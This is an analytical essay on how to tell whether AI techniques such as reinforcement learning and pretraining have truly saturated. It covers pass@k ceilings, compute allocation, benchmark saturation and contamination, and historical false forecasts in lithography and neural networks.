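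A better base model can also raise a reinforcement learning curve that has flattened. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* pretrained small models on human chess games and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles, where a program can check every move. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster.

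Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning is not in itself evidence that pretraining has saturated, although people often argue that it is. In the same experiments, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters as the total budget grew. A company with a growing budget may therefore spend a larger share of its compute on reinforcement learning even if the returns curves for both techniques have not changed.

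### Does training add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

Reinforcement learning would have a natural ceiling if it only made models more reliable at what they could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

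Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were well ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. The researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics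 problems and found that the base model wasn't just guessing, since at least one solution was sound for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

On this view, the base model's pass@256 is roughly the highest first-attempt accuracy that reinforcement learning can reach. Even if Yue and colleagues are right about this limit, training with each of the algorithms they compared ended more than 40 points below it.

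Several replies in 2026 dispute that the ceiling exists. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a model typically makes only eight attempts at each problem during training. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of eight is practically certain to succeed within 256. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can make it fail other problems. In their main experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

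In the same study, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, which hid the gain. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports similar gains and losses. Training with a standard algorithm made 5.4% of problems newly solvable, while 6.3% that the base model could solve became unsolvable. The net loss of about one point is a poor measure of how much the model learned.

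Failing all 256 attempts doesn't prove that a model couldn't solve a problem, though. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of the problems that seem newly solvable may have been barely solvable before.

Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of training on pass@k depends on the task. In mathematics, pass@1024 usually fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The researchers then compared the strategies that models used on 240 questions. After training, the model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to that question. A larger sample from the base model might have included those strategies. The researchers also used a theoretical model to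 show that training can raise or lower pass@k just by changing how often a model picks each of its existing strategies, so a change in pass@k doesn't show whether the model has learned a new one.

Other work from 2026 agrees more with Yue and colleagues. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internal representations of models doing arithmetic and concluded that training changes which answers they give but leaves their representation of reasoning errors much the same.

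For long tasks, the two positions may differ little in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time, it completes the task about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. It has learned no new step, but a task that was practically impossible is now feasible. Yue and colleagues' ceiling is therefore a poor guide to METR's longer tasks, where reliability over many steps is much of the difficulty.

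That still leaves problems that a model never solves. The common algorithms learn by comparing good attempts with bad ones, so they get no signal if every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on problems in a suitable order can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. If developers do this well, they may run out of suitable problems before the technique reaches its own limit.

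Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and far less training than the leading companies can afford. Nobody outside those companies can run the test on their products, because it requires access to the base model.

### The argument for a one-time boost

Progress from reinforcement learning could also slow without the technique approaching any ceiling. When reasoning models first appeared, developers used only a small part of their compute for it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, used 3.75% as much GPU time for that stage as for pretraining. A tenfold increase would raise the total for both stages by only about a third, but a second tenfold increase would bring reinforcement learning to nearly four times the GPU time of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only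 as fast as the total does.

Suppose a developer starts with 100 units of training compute, including 1 unit for reinforcement learning, and the total grows fourfold each year. The developer multiplies the reinforcement learning compute by ten every four months until it reaches half of the total. Each tenfold increase adds 5 points to the model's score.

| Month | Total compute | Reinforcement learning | Points gained in the last four months |
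|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | |
| 4 | 159 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 252 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 635 | 317 | 1.0 |

The gains fall by four fifths even though the returns curve hasn't changed. On a chart of scores by date, this would look the same as saturation. It is closer to an input pause, except that the developer never stopped adding compute and can't simply decide to end the slow period.

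In May 2025, Epoch AI projected a similar pattern for real models. If reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. It would then grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well. A more specific forecast from early 2026 was that the doubling time of METR's time horizon would return from about 3.5 months to the older 7 months by the end of that year. By then, two years at the faster rate would have made horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, a one-time lead equal to two years of progress at the old rate. Other forecasters expected a lead of less than one year.

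The first part of Epoch AI's projection can't be checked, because the companies haven't published how much reinforcement learning compute their 2026 models used. The effect on time horizons can be checked roughly. The longest measured horizon in November 2025 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. A year later the different paths would have led to the following values:

| Path from November 2025 | Doublings in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
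|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months throughout | 3.4 | 54 hours |
| Pace falling steadily to one doubling in 7 months | 2.6 | 30 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months throughout | 1.7 | 16 hours |

The best models had reached about 40 hours by November 2026. Measured in doublings, that is almost exactly halfway between the first two paths. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so we can't tell from these two endpoints whether the pace was steady or gradually slowed, but they do make an immediate return to the old trend unlikely.

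Other data count against even a gradual slowdown. In METR's November update, the fitted horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months, and the best ECI score rose as fast from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 as it had in the year before. METR also found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The early-2026 forecast was probably wrong about the year, but its prediction of a return to the old rate for all of 2027 could still prove right.

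The forecast may still have been right about reinforcement learning. It predicted the overall trend from that one technique by assuming that nothing else would speed up, but OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall about seven times as fast as before. If this offset smaller gains from reinforcement learning, the time horizon would have continued to rise much as it did. Charts of overall capability can't distinguish this from the simpler possibility that reinforcement learning never slowed. Compute figures for each training stage would help, as would a series of matched model pairs from a single leading developer.

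### Comparing models at equal inference cost

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to write much longer answers, so some of its apparent gains come from inference compute. To separate the two, a tester can run an older and a newer model at the same answer lengths. The scores here are imaginary:

| | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 46% |
| Newer model | 44% | 62% |

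If the older model normally writes 1,000 tokens and the newer one 10,000, users see a gain of 22 points. The share of that gain attributed to longer answers depends on which change the analyst makes first. Switching to the newer model at 1,000 tokens adds 4 points, and then lengthening its answers adds 18, or 82% of the gain. Lengthening the older model's answers first adds 6 points, or 27% of the gain, and then switching models adds 16. The results differ because 12 of the 22 points appear only when the newer training and the longer answers are combined.

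Toby Ord has argued that recent gains came mainly from longer answers. Longer answers make each question cost more, and users won't accept tenfold increases for long. If Ord is right, budgets will limit this source of progress, and the overall pace may fall back towards what it was before reasoning models.

One objection is that such an estimate depends on the order of the calculation. If older models can't make good use of 10,000 tokens, then the skill of using them comes from training, and METR's note on output tokens suggests that models do differ in this skill. A second objection is that some of the growth in tokens reflects harder tasks, since an AI that does a week's work will write more than one that does ten minutes' work. Newer models also don't always use more tokens. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on one security benchmark with substantially fewer.

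Ord's estimate seems most useful for understanding the cost of running models, since users who insisted on short answers would lose much of the recent progress. The estimate is weak evidence about whether the training behind that progress is still improving, because the same scores are consistent with very different contributions from training and inference compute.

Comparing two models at equal token counts can hide large differences in computation and price. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes, so a model with 10 billion active parameters can write ten times as many tokens as one with 100 billion for the same computation. Prices can differ even more. GPT-4.5's input price was 30 times GPT-4o's, so a tester could give GPT-4o many more attempts for the same money.

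Someone deciding which model to use should compare models at the same price. A forecaster who wants to know whether training has stalled should compare them at the same number of tokens or amount of computation, because prices include profit margins and fall as chips improve. It is best to test at several levels, since a newer model that leads only at high token counts has probably learned to use the extra tokens better, while a lead at every level suggests that the model is better in general.

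### A formal test for a plateau

At some point more inference compute stops helping. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) defines that point statistically. The researchers studied agents, which are models that work through a task with tools such as a web browser or a programming terminal. Whenever an agent tried to finish, they told it to keep working until its accumulated text, including tool results, reached a set budget. They started a new run for each budget.

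Let the budgets be c₁, c₂ and so on, in rising order. For each task, the tester calculates how much the success rate changes from budget c_k to the next one, and then averages these changes over all n tasks tested. The lower confidence bound on the gain is

C_k = d̄ − z × s × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here d̄ is the average change and s is its standard error. To estimate s, the tester repeatedly redraws n of the observed changes at random, with replacement, and sees how much their average varies. N is the number of tasks in the full benchmark, and the square root corrects for having tested a sizeable part of it. For a one-sided 95% bound, z is 1.645. If C_k is positive, the extra budget brought a statistically significant gain. The plateau is the budget reached by the last step with a positive bound:

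k* = max{k : C_k > 0} + 1

The plateau is at the first budget if no step has a positive bound, and beyond the range tested if every step has one.

Li and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 189 search tasks with budgets of 64,000, 80,000, 96,000, 112,000 and 128,000 tokens. The lower bound was positive for each of the first three increases and −0.045 for the last, from 112,000 to 128,000. The third increase was therefore the last significant one, which puts the plateau at 112,000 tokens.

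The definition makes claims about plateaus testable, but the result is easy to overinterpret. Suppose a fifth of the 189 tasks switch between right and wrong when the budget changes. A gain then has to be about 5 percentage points to count as significant, and the test would miss a true gain of 3 points about three quarters of the time. With more tasks, the same model might plateau at a higher budget.

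The steps also become smaller in relative terms. Going from 64,000 to 80,000 tokens is a 25% increase, but going from 112,000 to 128,000 is only a 14% increase. If every doubling of the budget added the same number of points, the last step would add 60% as much as the first. A model could therefore fail the test at the last step even if its returns still followed the earlier curve.

Two changes would turn this into a test for saturation. First, the tester could double the token budget at each step, which keeps the expected gain constant if returns are logarithmic. Second, the tester could check whether an upper confidence bound on the gain is below the gain predicted from the earlier curve, instead of checking whether the gain is above zero. The same procedure would work for reinforcement learning, with saved versions of a model from different stages of training in place of the token budgets.

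Small steps and noise don't seem to fully explain the agents' difficulties. For some combinations of model and subject, accuracy fell as the budget grew, occasionally from the first increase. Agents often got a task right with a small budget and wrong with a larger one, partly because the long record of earlier work interfered with their reasoning and partly because each run started from scratch. Asking the agents to summarise their progress, or giving them feedback from GPT-5, improved the scores, but they still levelled off. The models in this part of the study date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may since have trained newer ones to handle longer records.

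Running several attempts side by side avoids the long record but requires choosing between the attempts. In Li and colleagues' tests, going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by roughly half. But the agents often failed to recognise which attempt was correct, and GPT-5 was generally a worse judge than the agents themselves. Where a program can check the result, a user can keep the attempt that passes. On other tasks, extra attempts help only to the extent that the agent or another judge can identify the correct one.

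## When a flat score reflects the benchmark and not the technique

A benchmark near its ceiling can make a technique look stalled while the models are still improving. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives results for that model and its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1:

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Points gained | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 5.8 | 35% |
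| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 20.0 | 29% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6% | 74.6% | 22.0 | 46% |

The new model gained by far the fewest points on computer use, but it closed more of the remaining gap there than on business workflows. A forecaster who looked only at points would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's methods had almost stopped working for computer use.

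### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark's real ceiling is usually below 100%, because some questions have wrong answer keys or make no sense as written. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 answer keys are wrong. A model that answers one of those 50 questions correctly gets no credit. If its mistakes never match a wrong key, a model with a real error rate of e scores 0.95 × (1 − e).

| Real error rate | Score | Gain from halving the error rate |
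|---|---|---|
| 8% | 87.4% | |
| 4% | 91.2% | 3.8 points |
| 2% | 93.1% | 1.9 points |
| 1% | 94.1% | 1.0 point |
| 0.5% | 94.5% | 0.5 points |

Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% means 100 fewer mistakes in every 10,000 answers, but it raises the score by only about a point. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is also about a point, so the improvement could easily go unnoticed.

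Faulty keys can help detect leaked answers. A perfectly accurate model would score 95% on this benchmark, so a model that scores 98% must match many of the wrong keys, most likely because it had access to the answers.

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a check of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. They found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions, and in 61 cases the answer the models shared was correct. At least 1.2% of the keys are therefore in doubt, and any errors in the undisputed questions would raise that share.

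Programming benchmarks have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software repairs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often fail in this set have automatic tests that reject working solutions. Better programming can't raise the score on those tasks.

### Leaked test questions

Test questions can end up in training data, which researchers call contamination. This can make models look better than they are, but it can also hide progress. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions leak, and a model trained on them gets all 200 right. If it can solve 60% of such problems without having seen them, it also gets 480 of the other 800 right, for a score of 68%. The developer then removes the leaked pages and trains a better model, which can solve 68% of such problems without having seen them. It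 also scores 68%, so the chart shows a plateau.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests for contamination by comparing scores on two sets of mathematics problems. All the models in the comparison came out after MATH-500, but only some came out after February 6, 2025, the date the study uses for the AIME 2025 competition. If the later models had learned AIME answers from the web, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). Modest contamination is still possible, and the test can't detect leaks that affected MATH-500 as well.

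### Differences smaller than the noise

Even without faulty or leaked questions, a benchmark stops being useful once the differences between the best models are smaller than the random error. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so at a score of 80% the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.5 points. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that the top five models on this benchmark were within 1.3 points of one another. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has only 198 questions, so GPT-6 Astra's gain of 1.4 points, mentioned earlier, amounted to about three of them.

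Akhtar and colleagues studied how common this is, using 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that level, they call it stagnated. This is saturation of a test, which is different from saturation of a technique. Their index compares the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

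SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Index = e^(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. The index approaches 1 as the gap between the scores becomes small compared with the expected error. Values from 0.7 count as high and values from 0.9 as very high. Three imaginary benchmarks show how it behaves:

| Questions | Best score | Fifth-best score | Index | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
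| 400 | 95% | 92% | 0.86 | high |
| 10,000 | 95% | 92% | 0.48 | moderate |
| 400 | 40% | 38% | 0.98 | very high |

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. But the formula takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models stuck at around 40% get a higher value than five models at around 95%, as the last row of the table shows. The models at 40% still have plenty of room to improve, and they may well be stuck because a technique has stalled. The index can therefore identify a leaderboard that no longer separates the best models, but it can't identify the cause.

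The count also depends on the square root of n, which Akhtar and colleagues chose so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. Using n itself, the usual choice in statistics, would give the first benchmark in the table an index of 0.05. When they used n on the real data, the benchmarks' ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of them stayed in the same class out of five.

A benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Saturation was high in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those over five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age had a consistent effect in a regression that included the other properties. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the formula, as the first two rows of the table show.

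Several supposed safeguards made no clear difference. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple choice, and benchmarks generated from templates did no worse than others. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to last longer, but they were also newer. Keeping test questions private had no visible effect either, though only four benchmarks did this, too few to rule out an effect. Benchmarks with questions written by experts did seem to last longer.

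### The best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining

To judge whether a flat score reflects pretraining, it helps to know how much scores on that benchmark depend on pretraining at all. The *Prescriptive Scaling* study, published in February 2026, estimates this from about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones. For each finished model, the researchers recorded a benchmark score and the compute used to pretrain its base model. They then fitted an S-curve that about 98% of the models fall below:

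q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + bz)

z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, σ is the logistic curve, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and L is the most that compute can add. The constants a and b set the position and steepness of the curve. The fitting procedure penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above one, to keep it near the top of the data. The researchers used the 98% level rather than the single best score because every model family has outliers.

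At 10²⁴ pretraining operations, the curve gives attainable scores of 54% on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set, and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The researchers then fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On MMLU-Pro and three other benchmarks, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, the attainable score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

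MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 seem to respond to different techniques. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the best finished models with the same pretraining. On MATH Level 5 they score far below those models, so most of the gain there comes from later training. A year without progress on MMLU-Pro would therefore be weak evidence that reinforcement learning had saturated, because it may never have contributed much to that score.

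The researchers also estimated what the best models with 13 billion parameters, a fairly small size, could achieve at the beginning and end of the data:

| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

MATH Level 5 appears more saturated than MMLU-Pro because small models have almost reached the maximum score, so a larger model can beat them by at most 6 points. Many large models score below the best small model on MATH Level 5, which makes it look as if size no longer helps, but large models still have a clear lead on MMLU-Pro.

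But the study's own estimates suggest that size still matters in mathematics. If its coefficients use natural logarithms, a model ten times as large would go from 94% to about 99% on MATH Level 5 and from 52% to about 76% on MMLU-Pro. The gain in mathematics would be only about 5 points, but the larger model would get fewer than a fifth as many problems wrong.

### Getting more information out of a test

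The usual remedy is to switch to a harder benchmark. Amin proposes treating the old benchmark as no longer useful when the spread of the top five models' scores on it is less than 0.2 times the spread of their scores on another benchmark. The spread was 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond, a ratio of 0.14, which is below the threshold.

The rule is easy to apply, but the threshold is arbitrary, and choosing the five best models on the old test guarantees that their scores on it will be fairly close. As the next test, Amin suggests Humanity's Last Exam, discussed below, or IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. Models already scored 87% to 94% on IFEval when the paper came out in May 2026, which left little room for improvement.

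Testers can also require consistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 easy prompts in families of four similar prompts. One task, for example, was to count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but scored 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts.

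But a larger spread isn't always better evidence. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 96% of the time gets four out of four 85% of the time, and one that succeeds 98% of the time does so 92% of the time. The gap grows from 2 points to 7, but 544 prompts make only 136 families of four, so the standard error grows by about the same factor. Strict scoring is useful mainly because it measures reliability, which matters a lot in long tasks. Testers need more questions or attempts to detect smaller differences in ability.

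*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an October study from LASR Labs and several other institutions, looks at how models solve the problems they get right. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and, for each group, kept only the questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. An AI judge compared correct solutions in pairs, and the researchers used earlier models of known ability to turn these comparisons into an ability estimate for each new model. They checked the estimates against the new models' results on harder questions.

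Across 16 models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that ignored the solutions. But the baseline was weak because it gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones, which assumes no progress. Extending the trend might have predicted much better. The judge's advantage was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in mathematics or science.

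More worryingly, the method failed when reasoning models arrived. In mathematics in early 2025, the judge badly underestimated their ability, with a squared error of 6.20 compared with 0.24 for ordinary models. Hiding the written reasoning from the judge cut the error only by about half. The judge had learned to recognize ability in models built with older techniques. It can therefore help fill a gap between benchmarks, but it is unreliable just when a new technique takes over.

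### When scores rise because developers train for the test

The opposite error is to read general progress into gains on related benchmarks that developers have trained for. Suppose an analyst averages five benchmarks, three of them about programming. If a developer trains heavily on programming, those three might rise by 15 points each while the other two stay flat. The average rises by 9 points, although most abilities haven't improved.

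A developer can raise a score without any leaked questions by training on thousands of similar problems, and the model will then do well even on a new test in the same style. The comparison of AIME 2025 with MATH-500 can't detect this, because practice in competition mathematics raises both scores. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that progress on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected models' exposure during training to the software projects its tasks come from.

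Comparing different kinds of test is more informative. Amin fitted a line through the scores of 34 models:

GPQA Diamond = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified + 46.4

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79.6% on the programming test and 74.1% on the science test, 13 points below the 87.2% that the line predicts. Amin reads this as a sign that Anthropic had emphasised coding in that release. But 95% of new models should fall within 16 points of the line, so the gap could be ordinary variation. Increasing inference compute alone changed one OpenAI model's distance from the line by 7.8 points.

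Tests that developers have had little reason to train for are a better check. This is why WeirdML's steady trend was informative. Kelly and colleagues' easy prompts may also be useful. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these prompts than with text.

### How long a low score remains evidence

Benchmarks also give less information when scores are near the bottom of the scale. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of expert-level questions in January 2025, and the best model scored 8%. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which suggests that the low initial score was not a sign that language models were near their limit.

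The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the questions had changed. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that the organisers cut the set to 2,500 questions in April 2025, removing errors the public had reported and questions that were easy to answer with a web search. Models scored about the same on the new version.

Tools explain only a small part of the rise. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on *Humanity's Last Exam* without tools and 64.7% with them, according to an online copy of its model card. Testers blocked websites known to discuss the questions and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. If tools also added about 8 points to Fable 5.2's score, it would still score about 66% without them.

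The first score was low partly by design, because the organisers had rejected questions that leading models could already answer. The shape of the scale matters too. Suppose ability improved at a constant pace, so that the log-odds of a correct answer rose by the same amount every month between the two reported scores. Extending that pace backwards as well gives these scores:

| Date | Score at a constant pace |
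|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1% |
| January 2025 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 37% |
| November 2026 | 74% |

The score rises by 7 points in the first year and 29 in the second, even though the underlying pace doesn't change. A forecaster in early 2025 would have seen an almost flat line near zero and might have concluded that the technique had reached its limit.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) still separates the leading models, since GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% in Anthropic's comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes HLE-Diamond, a newer version that the company runs without tools. Half of its 1,000 questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Tracking the two halves separately could hint at how individual techniques are progressing, because factual recall depends heavily on pretraining.

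### Deciding what a flat family of benchmarks means

When several related benchmarks stop rising, a forecaster can work through these checks in order:

1. **Could the tests have detected the expected gain?** The technique's earlier returns curve gives a rough idea of how many points the new models should have gained. At scores around 80%, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain takes about 2,600 questions if the two models' errors are independent. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces that number. If the tests are too small, the flat scores aren't evidence of anything.

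2. **What do the best models still get wrong?** Specialists should check a sample of the failures. If most of these questions are faulty, the models have reached the benchmark's real ceiling.

3. **Are the models also level on harder, newer questions?** The questions should test the same skill and date from after the models' training, so that leaks can't affect the result. If the newer models do better on them, the technique may still be working, and the old benchmarks were hiding it.

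4. **Did developers put more into the technique?** If the scores are flat even on good questions of suitable difficulty, the next thing to check is compute and data. With no increase in either, an input pause is a sufficient explanation.

5. **Does more of the technique still help elsewhere?** The best comparison uses models that differ only in how much of the technique they received, such as saved versions from one training run. The tests should include skills the developer had little reason to target. If the scores rise on other skills, the limit is specific to this family of tasks. If they miss the expected gains across the board despite much more input, the technique itself has probably saturated.

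## Past judgements that a technology was exhausted

Experts have declared technologies exhausted for decades, and enough time has passed to check many of their judgements. Several were wrong by a wide margin. But processor clock speeds did stop rising around 2005, although processors kept improving overall.

### Optical lithography

Chip makers print circuits with light. A machine known as an aligner projects the pattern through a lens onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, the resist. From 1977, industry experts forecast that light would soon reach its limit and that X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, would take over. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, traced these forecasts back to their assumptions. The experts had started from a standard formula:

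Smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength / NA

The numerical aperture, NA, measures lens size, and k₁ depends on the optics, the resist and production process. The experts took k₁ to be 1.0, the largest usable aperture to be 0.167, and the shortest practical wavelength of light to be 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). These values give a limit of 0.24 / 0.167, or 1.44 micrometres.

Two separate arguments supported the figure of 0.167, which must have made the limit look solid. The aligners of the time used mirrors, which are hard to make with a larger numerical aperture (NA). A larger aperture also reduces the depth of focus (0.5 × wavelength / NA²), the distance over which the image stays sharp. Chip makers wanted this distance to be three times the smallest feature, as a margin for error, which also limited the aperture to about 0.167.

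Both arguments failed within a few years. Aligners with glass lenses instead of mirrors came out in 1978, and Nikon and Canon then made lenses with apertures that the industry had thought impossible. Chip makers learned to work with a depth of focus no larger than the smallest feature. Better resists and tighter process control lowered k₁ to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in research. These changes lowered the theoretical limit step by step:

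| Change | k₁ | Aperture | Limit, in micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of the late 1970s | 1.0 | 0.167 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Smaller margin for focus | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Better resists and process control | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The limit fell by a factor of six with no change in wavelength, the one variable that the experts had treated as decisive.

By the early 1990s the experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and again expected a replacement within a few years. A trade-press article by Griff Resor describes a later roadmap that put the end of optical lithography after the 0.13-micrometre generation. That forecast also soon proved wrong. According to the chip-industry website SemiWiki, optical methods eventually reached the 14-nanometre generation, though such names no longer match a real dimension on the chip. Chip makers didn't begin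 moving their finest layers to extreme ultraviolet light until about 2019, four decades after the first forecasts.

Acting on these forecasts was expensive. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. According to Pease, electron beams had produced 10-nanometre features by 1963, yet the programmes of the 1970s and 1980s failed to displace optical machines. The first X-ray aligners were designed for features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by the early 1990s X-ray machines had to produce features close to 0.1 micrometres to compete.

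### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical critique of the simplest neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. The best-known function it can't compute is "exactly one of these two inputs is on". With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, four conditions would have to hold:

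- Both inputs off: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on: w₁ > t
- Only the second on: w₂ > t
- Both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third turns on only when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered the simplest networks. Their doubt that more complex networks would achieve much was a guess, and it turned out to be too pessimistic.

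Enthusiasm for neural networks then cooled for more than a decade. According to cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Frank Rosenblatt, who had built the early perceptrons, lost some of his research funding. The lack of progress in the 1970s was poor evidence that the technique was exhausted, because so little money and effort were going into it. Neural networks returned in the 1980s, when researchers had a practical way to train several layers at once.

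### What Marcus claimed in 2022

Marcus's essay was mainly about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, and its text was more cautious than its title. He suggested that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". His evidence was that larger models had improved little on truthfulness, reasoning, common sense and toxicity. He also argued that predicting words is different from understanding them, and that scaling laws are observed patterns that could stop holding.

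The essay recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols. Its main evidence was a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, where a purely symbolic system beat the best deep learning entries by 3 to 1.

Several of these points have held up. Schaeffer and colleagues later showed how poorly the loss predicts a model's answers to individual questions, and much of the progress since 2022 has come from techniques other than larger pretraining runs. The warning about reasoning has held up poorly, since reasoning models are also neural networks and soon far outscored GPT-4o on competition mathematics. Marcus could claim some credit because the automatic checkers used in RLVR are ordinary symbolic programs, but the trained model works through the problems without them.

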